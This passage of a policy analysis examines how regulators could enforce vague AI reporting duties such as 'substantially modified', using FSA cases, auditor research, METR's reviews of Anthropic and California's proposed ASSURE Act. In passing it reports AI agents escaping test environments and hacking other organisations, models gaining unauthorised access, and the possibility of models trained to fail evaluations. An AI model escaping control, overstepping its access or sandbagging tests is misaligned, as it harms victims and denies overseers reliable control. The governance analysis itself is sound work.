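| 27 February | The media report the bid, and Prudential tells the FSA that afternoon | — |

Prudential argued that Principle 11 was so broad that the FSA had to read it narrowly to be fair. It said a company should be able to predict whether its silence would break the law, and pointed to the FSA's guidance on changes of control, under which firms should "as a minimum" discuss them before concluding a formal agreement. Prudential also thought the deal was not yet likely enough to report.

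The FSA replied that the guidance gave examples and did not list everything the duty covered. It treated the deal's likelihood as only one consideration, and the possible effect on the financial system as equally important. A bid that could transform an insurer with 7 million British customers therefore called for early notice, even though it might fail. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning for an update that has a 10% chance of giving a model a dangerous ability. If the possible harm is great enough, the developer can't wait to report the update until it is sure the model has that ability.

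The FSA accepted two limits on its power. It would not find a breach where its own guidance suggested the conduct was acceptable, and it would punish a firm only if the firm should reasonably have realised it had to disclose. Prudential's reliance on the "minimum" in the guidance still seems understandable. A regulator that publishes a minimum should say whether meeting it is enough.

The case also shows that, even when a company did think about its duty, officials can check whether the wrong concerns influenced its decision. The FSA accepted that Prudential had considered its obligations and had not broken them deliberately or recklessly. But the directors feared that the FSA might leak the bid, and the FSA found that this fear had influenced their timing when it should not have. An AI developer that postponed a report to avoid alerting competitors would make a similar mistake.

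The FSA fined the insurer £16 million, about 1.5% of its net profit for 2010. It also fined the parent company £14 million for breaking a separate principle for listed companies, bringing the total to £30 million, and publicly censured Tidjane Thiam, the group's chief executive.

Prudential's silence about the bid looked worse because FSA staff had questioned it in detail, at the meeting on 12 February, about growth in Asia and plans to raise capital. Prudential discussed its Asian expansion at length without mentioning the bid. California officials could use the same technique at little cost by asking each large developer, every three months, which models it had changed since its last report and why it had not reported those changes. SB 53 doesn't oblige a developer to answer such questions, but a materially false answer about catastrophic risk would violate the Act.

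Neither case proves that a court would accept the FSA's approach. Goldman settled, and Prudential withdrew its appeal to a tribunal. The FSA also had regular contact with both firms and could impose the fines itself, while California has to persuade a judge.

### Principles alongside detailed rules

A company might argue that a regulator that has written detailed rules cannot demand more under a vague principle. British banks tried this argument in 2011. They had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower cannot work. In one year, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 89% of the complaints it received about these sales. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) told firms to take its principles into account when they handled complaints. The British Bankers Association objected that the principles could not add to the specific rules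 the FSA had already written for selling this insurance.

Ouseley (2011), in *R (British Bankers Association) v The Financial Services Authority*, dismissed the banks' challenge on all grounds and held that principles could add to specific rules. The FSA's handbook had already warned firms that its other rules "should not be viewed as exhausting the implications of the Principles themselves". Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost to the industry at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. The banks chose not to appeal, according to Solicitors Journal's *consumer* update.

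For AI, this supports Braithwaite's combination of a binding principle and a list of examples, provided the law clearly says the list is incomplete. SB 53 contains no such statement. The judgment would also have little direct authority in California, and it concerned customer compensation under a statute that gave the FSA wide rule-making powers.

### How omissions come to light

Regulators can assess a developer's judgement only if they know there is something to investigate. ARI, an American advocacy group, said in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the Act "merely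 provides disclosure of intentions".

Even the FSA, which supervised both firms closely, was lucky in its two leading cases. It learned about the Wells Notice when another regulator published a complaint, and about the AIA bid after someone leaked it to the press.

Whistleblowers can tell regulators about omissions that leave no public trace. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Act may not protect an engineer who trained the model but doesn't manage its risks, or a contractor who tested it. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report violations of state law to the government, but contractors may still be unprotected.

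The Goldman case also suggests that regulators should not rely on whistleblowers. Several managers knew about the Wells Notice, but none of them told the compliance department because they thought somebody else was dealing with it. In a large AI company, many engineers could likewise know about a retrained model without realising that the company had not reported it.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. Records from that channel would be among the most useful documents to subpoena, since they could show that staff had warned the company before a release.

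Regulators can compare how developers report similar changes. If five companies publish new reports after giving their models permission to run code on outside servers, an official can ask why a sixth that made the same change published nothing. The comparison doesn't prove a violation, because the sixth company may have better safeguards, but it gives the official a specific question with almost no work.

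**Model evaluations.** An official could run the same security test on every major model each month and ask the developer for an explanation when a score jumps. The official needs no special legal power to test the product that ordinary customers buy. But the developer's safeguards could block the test, and the official would not see models that a developer uses only internally. A proper comparison requires access to both the old and the new version, preferably with the safeguards off.

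Document requests and subpoenas can produce the whole file, but the official needs a reason to ask and must know what to ask for. A request for "all documents about safety" may produce thousands of pages or, as California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI, mostly public material. A request for the test results, reviewer's note and release messages for one named update is easier to answer and harder to evade.

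### European and Californian powers

The European Commission can obtain the evidence for these four questions much more easily than California can. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from model providers and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, and the Attorney General can sue. *SB 53* also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the office.

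| Power | European Commission | California Office of Emergency Services | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, with fines for refusal or misleading answers | Not under SB 53 | Yes, by subpoena; a court decides if the company resists |
| Test the model | Yes, including through access to source code | Not under SB 53 | No standing power |
| Order safety measures | Yes, including withdrawal from the market | Not under SB 53 | Must ask a court |
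| Impose a penalty | Yes | No | Must ask a court |

The Attorney General can subpoena a developer under general investigative powers, even if the developer hasn't admitted a reportable incident. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* covers the use of these subpoenas after the agents' escapes. But the Attorney General doesn't normally supervise developers, and the office that receives developers' reports can't demand the evidence behind them. For the system to work well, the two offices would have to share their suspicions with each other.

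California may change this. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to study whether independent bodies should verify developers' filings, and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should include more losses of control. The resulting recommendations in November went further and proposed that the state set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials cannot use the proposed powers unless the legislature grants them.

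### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first large test concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was making inquiries with both companies. By 6 December, the companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not opened any formal investigations by then, but could do so as early as this month.

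Constantin reported that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies, arguing that an exemption for research covers the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market, so a company testing an unreleased model in a sandbox can argue that its duties had not begun, even if the test went badly.

The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that hacks another company is operating in the real world. The companies would answer that they never meant to run a real-world test, which is reasonable, since the Act seems to define such testing as something planned. The Commission could also point out that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its release. Its case would be stronger still if any of the models involved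 was already on sale.

The exemption therefore looks strongest for a model the company has never released. If the lawyers are right about those models, the regulator with the best investigative powers may be unable to use those powers on some of the most dangerous tests.

### Staff and expertise

A small staff could carry out these reviews. If there are 30 important updates a year across the industry, as assumed earlier, and two specialists spend three weeks on each file, reviewing them all would take 180 working weeks, or about four full-time specialists. Reviewing a random third would take fewer than two. These figures are invented, and a disputed case could occupy a whole team for months, but there are few enough developers for a regulator to know each one well.

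Finding the specialists is harder. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped write argues that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and decide how to triage information about incidents. The report's contributors illustrate the competition for staff. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. The state can use private auditors for some of this work, but it still needs people who can tell whether an auditor has missed something.

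Regulators also need to prioritize among unreported changes. An office with two specialists should probably start with updates that affect a dangerous capability or remove a safeguard, and with developers that have reported unusually little. It could also review a few other files at random, so that no company could be sure of escaping review.

### Hindsight

Regulators will often review a developer's judgement because something has gone wrong. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. After an attack, an evaluation score of 60% looks like an obvious warning, even if ten other models with similar scores have caused no trouble.

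The British banks made a related complaint, summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the FSA was judging past sales by standards that were not in its handbook at the time. Brown, in *Precedent set for how ‘principles-based’ regulation operates in practice*, called the judgment controversial because the FSA had applied its principles retrospectively. The principles themselves were in force when the banks made the sales, which partly answers the complaint. But a company can know the wording of a principle without knowing how an official will interpret it five years later. An AI regulator should not condemn a developer's decision on the basis of guidance issued later.

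Regulators can also reduce hindsight bias when they review files. They could remove everything dated after the decision and give the July file to outside experts along with files on nine updates that caused no harm, without revealing which was which. If most of the experts found the July decision reasonable, the official would have a good reason to drop the case. This is harder after a famous incident, because the experts may recognise the model.

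Punishing some omissions that did no damage also helps. The FSA fined Goldman without deciding whether the allegations against Tourre were true. It fined Prudential after the AIA deal had collapsed, and accepted that the late notice had not affected markets. In both cases, the FSA judged the failure to report in time by what the company knew then.

### Selective enforcement

A vague duty also gives officials more freedom to choose whom to punish. OpenAI has complained that California singled it out, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised access by their own models. California may have good reasons for starting with OpenAI, including the number of incidents the state alleges. The Commission has avoided part of this criticism by questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic.

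Prudential complained that its fine was unprecedented, and the FSA agreed that it had no similar decisions for comparison. Earlier Principle 11 cases had mostly involved small brokers and advisers who submitted incorrect reports, according to Milbank's *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures its CEO* (2013). The first large company to be penalised will have no close precedent to consult, but the regulator can make later cases more predictable by explaining its decision, as the FSA did when its notice answered Prudential's arguments one by one. Other developers would learn much less from a short settlement in which a developer paid without admitting anything.

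The more serious danger is that officials will mostly catch the companies that publish the most, which would give developers another reason to write vaguely. Officials could reduce this bias by asking every large developer for the same documents on the same date. They would then also see files from companies that publish little, and a company could not lower its chance of an investigation by saying less in public.

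## Guidance, technical standards and auditors

A written explanation of what "substantially modified" means in practice would help officials judge whether a developer should have reported a change. Legislatures often leave it to others to write one. An agency can adopt rules or publish guidance, engineers can agree on a technical standard, and an auditor can check whether the company followed any of them. Courts must apply some of these documents but can ignore others.

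### Rules and guidance in New York and California

An agency's rule has the force of law if the legislature gave the agency power to make it. New York's office has general power to adopt rules under the RAISE Act, so it could define a substantially modified model as one that scores at least ten points higher on a named security test than the last version the developer reported on. The office would normally have to publish its proposal and accept comments for at least 60 days. Once the rule took effect, a developer that ignored it would be breaking the law, unless a court found that the office had exceeded its powers or acted irrationally.

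California's Office of Emergency Services can't do the same, because its narrower rulemaking power doesn't cover the change triggers. ARI was not very concerned about this at state level, since California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend its own Act. But ARI thought a federal law would need an agency with authority to adjust which models, framework elements and incidents the law covers, because Congress can take years to make even a change that everyone agrees on. Even in California, five months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the introduction of a bill to widen the incident definition.

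The office could publish an informal guide instead, but California's Government Code forbids state agencies to enforce a general guideline that they have not adopted through formal rulemaking. Lawyers call such a guideline an "underground regulation". In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to give any weight to an overtime policy that labour officials had put in a manual without formal rulemaking. A guide stating that a ten-point gain always counts as substantial would invite the same challenge. Examples that only help developers to comply would be safer, but the Attorney General could not sue a company just for departing from them.

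The California Legislature told the office to set up the mechanism through which large developers submit their summaries of internal-use risk. As a more modest step, the office could include on the form an optional question about which models the developer has changed since its last summary. There is also plenty of private advice. For example, the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped write covers how detailed frameworks should be, but it has no legal force.

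### From "substantially modified" to a test result

The table follows the phrase through five documents in New York. Only the first wording is real.

| Document | Author | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | "Substantially modified version" | Binding |
| Rule | New York's office | A version whose ability to carry out cyberattacks has risen materially since the last version reported | Binding |
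| Guidance | New York's office | A gain of ten percentage points is normally material | Persuasive, but the developer can argue otherwise |
| Technical standard | Standards body | Run 1,000 simulated attacks on each version, with the same tools and time limit and with safeguards off | None by itself; binding if the rule requires it |
| Audit record | Auditor | 40% in March and 60% in July, both under the required procedure | Evidence |

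In the silent retraining example, the state's lawyer would no longer have to explain the word "substantially" to a judge. The lawyer would show that the score rose by 20 points, and the developer would have to explain why its case was not normal.

The technical standard settles details that lawyers are badly placed to choose, such as how many simulated attacks to run on each version. With 200 attacks, as in the earlier comparison with 200 questions, the standard error is five points, and a ten-point gain would appear by chance about once in 44 comparisons. With 1,000 attacks, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and a ten-point gain by chance becomes very unlikely.

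However, the later documents cover less than the statute does. The statute could apply to a model that has become better at helping someone build a biological weapon, but this rule covers only cyberattacks. The developer could also train its model to fail the simulated attacks while keeping most of its real ability. Because the rule says "normally", the office could still act on a dangerous nine-point gain, and a developer could explain why an 11-point gain was harmless.

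### The legal effect of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has already built several of these layers. The Code of Practice turns the broad duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into procedures, such as updating the Model Report.

The Code isn't binding law. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed it on 1 August 2025 as one way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and explain to the AI Office why those are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

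Signing the Code doesn't protect a company from fines. The AI Office will consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. It also promised that, during the first year, it would not penalise signatories for failing to implement everything at once, but that year ended in August 2026, when the enforcement powers began. Latham & Watkins expected investigations of signatories to focus on whether their measures met the Code's requirements.

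Suppose two companies fail to report the same kind of retraining, and only one has signed the Code. With the signatory, the AI Office can start from the Code's text, which lists further training among the possible grounds for an update. The other company can argue that Article 55 never mentions updates. The AI Office could reply that nobody can keep assessing a risk without looking at what has changed, and ask what the company did instead. It could use the Code as an example of good practice, but Latham & Watkins pointed out that holding a non-signatory to the Code would undermine its voluntary status.

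This arrangement gives companies a reason to accept precise commitments, because signatories have less to prove about their general approach. However, signing also gives officials a clearer text to enforce against them. The Code still contains plenty of open-ended wording. For instance, Latham & Watkins thought it left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unresolved.

### Harmonised technical standards

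A harmonised technical standard has a stronger effect than the Code. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write one, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the published standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that chooses another method has to prove that the method works.

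In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping and quality management, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation was a quality-management standard called prEN 18286, in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the rest, including permission to skip a final vote on some drafts, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The delays were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

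The quality-management standard is the most relevant to model changes. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing modifications, so a standard that supports the article has to cover those procedures. But the Commission's 2023 request for standards concerned high-risk systems such as recruitment software, not frontier models. Neither a company that silently retrains a frontier model nor the officials investigating it can rely on these standards.

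In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals or "when significant changes are proposed or occur". The word "significant" is close to the term legislators chose. The organisation decides what counts as significant, documents its method, and shows the auditor that it followed that method.

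ISO/IEC 42001 reasonably sets no single test score, because it is meant to work for a bank or a hospital as well as an AI laboratory, and no one score would suit all of them. A technical standard written only for frontier models could be more exact, but it would need agreed tests, which don't exist yet for several of the most serious risks. The standard in the New York example would also need frequent revision, because a fixed set of simulated attacks can become too easy within a year, and a three-year drafting process is far too slow to keep up. Standards bodies could specify how to run a comparison, which changes slowly, and leave the choice of tests to an agency.

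### Private standards bodies and the EU courts

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and the experts on their committees mostly work for organisations that can afford to send them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Critics argue that if following the committee's standards creates a legal presumption of compliance, companies are in effect writing the law that applies to them. The public usually has to buy a technical standard to read it.

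The EU Court of Justice has addressed parts of this objection in two cases. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its stone supplier after the stone swelled and cracked the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The contract referred to an Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether EU judges could interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court of Justice held that they could, because the standard implemented EU legislation and formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its drafting and published its reference.

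In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court held that people have an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law, since they may need them to work out their rights and obligations. It annulled the refusal but did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright.

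These judgments answer the objection only in part. Under them, judges can interpret a harmonised AI standard, and a parent, a journalist or a small company can ask to read it, but the same people still sit on the committee. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a weak standard, and the AI Act lets it write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies deliver late or produce poor work. Officials can use these powers properly only if they know enough to recognise a weak text.

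The judgments also make private drafting slower and more formal. Once a technical standard counts as law, the Commission has to check it more carefully before publishing the reference. The delay is a real drawback for rules that must keep up with AI models, but the alternative is to let companies choose the test without anyone outside the industry reviewing it.

### What an auditor can certify

When a developer must report substantially modified models, an auditor can certify that the developer has a process for identifying them, that it followed the process, or that its judgement was sound. Readers of an audit report may easily assume the third when the auditor checked only the first.

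An auditor can check that a process exists from a few documents in perhaps a day. To check that staff followed it, the auditor takes a sample of updates and looks for the signed review, the test results and the right comparison version. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers roughly these two checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate shows that an accredited body examined the company's management system, but not that any particular model is safe.

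An auditor judging soundness has to repeat some of the developer's reasoning. METR (2026) did this in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks from automating AI research. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used its models. A process auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place and that its results appeared in the report. METR examined the number of people surveyed and the precision and framing of the questions, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from judging the conclusion false.

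An auditor who certifies soundness under a principle needs to understand frontier AI about as well as the developer does. Competent auditors will sometimes disagree, because a principle, unlike a rule, doesn't provide a fixed test such as whether a score rose by ten points. The law should therefore treat a certificate of soundness as an expert opinion.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify a developer's practices as a whole rather than its individual models. Developers already update a model's weights almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, so it may soon be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of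 the models.

Certifying the company would avoid many arguments about which updates were substantial. But the public would mostly learn that the company has good habits, and the developer that silently retrained its model may have had good habits too. Ball also wanted several certifiers to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because research on pollution audits found serious problems when companies could choose their own auditor.

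### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, run with the regulator's help.

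Roughly half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other engineers to measure a random sample of the same plants again;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, one of the main air pollutants. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

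Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new terms. They clearly knew how to take a correct reading, so training alone would not have fixed the problem.

AI developers should not choose their auditors or control the auditors' fees. A state could charge each large developer a levy, put the money into a fund, and assign auditors from an approved list. It could also have a second team rerun a tenth of the tests. If six developers each paid a hypothetical $2 million a year, the fund would collect $12 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

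Two differences limit the comparison. First, Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them depend on good relations with the developers. Choosing auditors at random from such a short list may not make them very independent. Second, an engineer can check a smokestack reading by measuring again, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. Rechecks would therefore work well for test scores but much less well for the judgement that a gain is minor.

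The experiment also tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or rechecks. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get weaker results.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the best current example of an outsider judging a developer's conclusions in depth. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and the two organisations agreed the terms themselves.

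Access varied widely between reviews. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a relatively lightweight exercise based solely on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could assess the report's arguments but not check what they were based on. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

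In the next, much more extensive assessment, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment. The assessment took more than 27 person-weeks for one question at one company, compared with the six assumed earlier for reviewing an unreported update.

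METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

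The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so calling it false would go too far, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out the company's own doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

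Even a precise threshold would have left room for dispute. Suppose a law required a report as soon as a developer's progress doubled. If the estimate were 1.9, with an uncertainty interval extending well above and below two, the developer and an official could disagree in good faith about whether a report was due. The legislature would have to specify how to treat that uncertainty, for example by requiring a report once the upper end of the interval passes two. An auditor could then check the calculation without deciding what the true figure was.

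Only someone who had seen the private report could have noticed the difference between the two versions. A process auditor would have found that Anthropic wrote a risk report, obtained an outside review and published both.

However, the public can't check METR's reasoning very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere might be dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would want the same redactions.

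METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is better than a report that has the same gaps but doesn't disclose them, because readers know how much they are taking on trust.

A regulator could solve most of this problem by receiving the full version in confidence. The EU Code already requires signatories to include available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office. California has no such requirement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why such a requirement matters even when a company asks for no specific redactions. In the February report it reviewed, Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR did not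 review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

METR could publish unwelcome findings without legal backing, and Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing to terms that allowed this. But a company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, and a developer has less reason to enter one if it has more to hide.

### California's voluntary audits

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that a California Assembly committee added mandatory third-party audits to SB 53 in July 2025. The final Act does not require them.

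By mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, described the two main audit laws:

- SB 813 creates a voluntary system of auditors with state credentials. The criteria for choosing them are due by 1 May 2027. If somebody later sues a developer over harm, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.
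- AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for AI auditors from 2029, with requirements on independence and reporting.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to be audited, so the developer that silently retrained its model could choose not to hire an auditor. SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal but offers developers a much smaller reward, since a court can still find an audited company liable. AB 1405 regulates the auditors, which should make it harder to sell a worthless certificate.

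Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### The proposed ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would amend SB 53 and place evaluators assigned by the state inside large developers. These "embedded evaluators" would work at the company, as METR did at Anthropic, but the company could not choose or remove them.

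*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, summarises the bill. The table compares the bill's main changes with current law.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
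| Independent oversight | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Critical safety incident | Four narrow categories | Wider, to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
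| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can order containment or disclosure |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, that the bill lowers the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk. Developers would then be legally required to assess the speed of AI research, which METR studied by agreement.

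Under the new deadlines, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. If it discovered the attack on 13 July, the report would have been due on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the breach. A notice sent that quickly would contain little, so officials would need the power to demand a fuller account later. They could also ask an on-site evaluator.

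Embedded evaluators could help most with changes that nobody reports. An evaluator who attends the release meeting can ask, before the decision is made, why the July version needs no new report. The requirement to assess models before internal use would also cover the period before deployment, which SB 53's transparency reports don't. But a duty to assess each model still needs some test for when a retrained version counts as a new model.

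The bill has its own section on penalties, and their size will matter. Suppose an evaluator raises the chance of detecting the silent retraining from 20% to 80%, and the chance that a court finds a breach from 50% to 90%. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty rises from $100,000 to $720,000. A developer that would lose $5 million by delaying a release would still expect to save money by not reporting the retraining.

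According to Newsweek, the office could issue an emergency order suspending a model's training, use or release. Such an order could be costly for the developer, and a badly judged one could interrupt services that hospitals or businesses depend on. The more severe the possible order, the more precisely the law should describe the emergency that justifies it.

Having the state assign evaluators is consistent with the results from Gujarat, where assignment was combined with central payment and rechecks. Evaluators who spend years at one company may still adopt its point of view, and may hope to work there later. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years, but a limit of one or two years would be more sensible at an AI company. Embedded evaluators should also answer only to the state, unlike the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA while Boeing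 paid them.

Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill but expected its technical problems to need fixing. Mowshowitz also answered in advance the objection that such laws protect the largest laboratories from competition, arguing that the bill would put them at a disadvantage because its meaningful restrictions apply only to them. That argument is mostly convincing for the requirement to accept evaluators, which would apply only to companies spending more than $100 million a year. But the lower computing threshold will bring some smaller developers under the other duties, including the one-hour deadline, which is demanding for a company without staff on call at night.

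Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring the bill with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. He would also enforce it, so his support suggests that his office finds its present powers inadequate. Several OpenAI employees, speaking for themselves, also welcomed the bill.

Some of the proposed requirements could conflict with the draft federal Great American AI Act, according to Newsweek. Timing is also a problem. Moses pointed out that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat them as urgent. Without that vote, an ASSURE Act passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, and until then the state would depend on evaluators whom the developers invite.

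## How courts interpret open-ended duties

An evaluator inside a company could prove what the company changed and how the new version scored, but a judge would still have to decide whether those facts made the model "substantially modified". As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted that phrase or ruled on any reporting duty in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The closest decision concerns another California law, on training data.

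Judges have interpreted other vague terms for decades. They have worked out what counts as a "material" fact, a "reasonably practicable" precaution and "reasonable" data security, usually without setting a numerical threshold.

### Materiality in securities law

American companies may not mislead investors by leaving out a "material" fact. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The justices worried that under too low a standard, managers who feared liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". AI developers that send a notice about every trivial update would cause the same problem.

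The test is harder to apply to something that may never happen. From 1976, representatives of Basic Incorporated held meetings with Combustion Engineering. In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger or knew why its shares were trading so heavily. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share, and investors who had sold their shares before the announcement sued.

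In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Basic's proposed bright-line rule, under which merger talks would become material only once the companies had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Court accepted that such a rule would be easier to follow, but wrote that "ease of application alone is not an excuse" for ignoring the purpose of the securities laws. It instead judged materiality by balancing the probability that an event will happen against its magnitude if it does.

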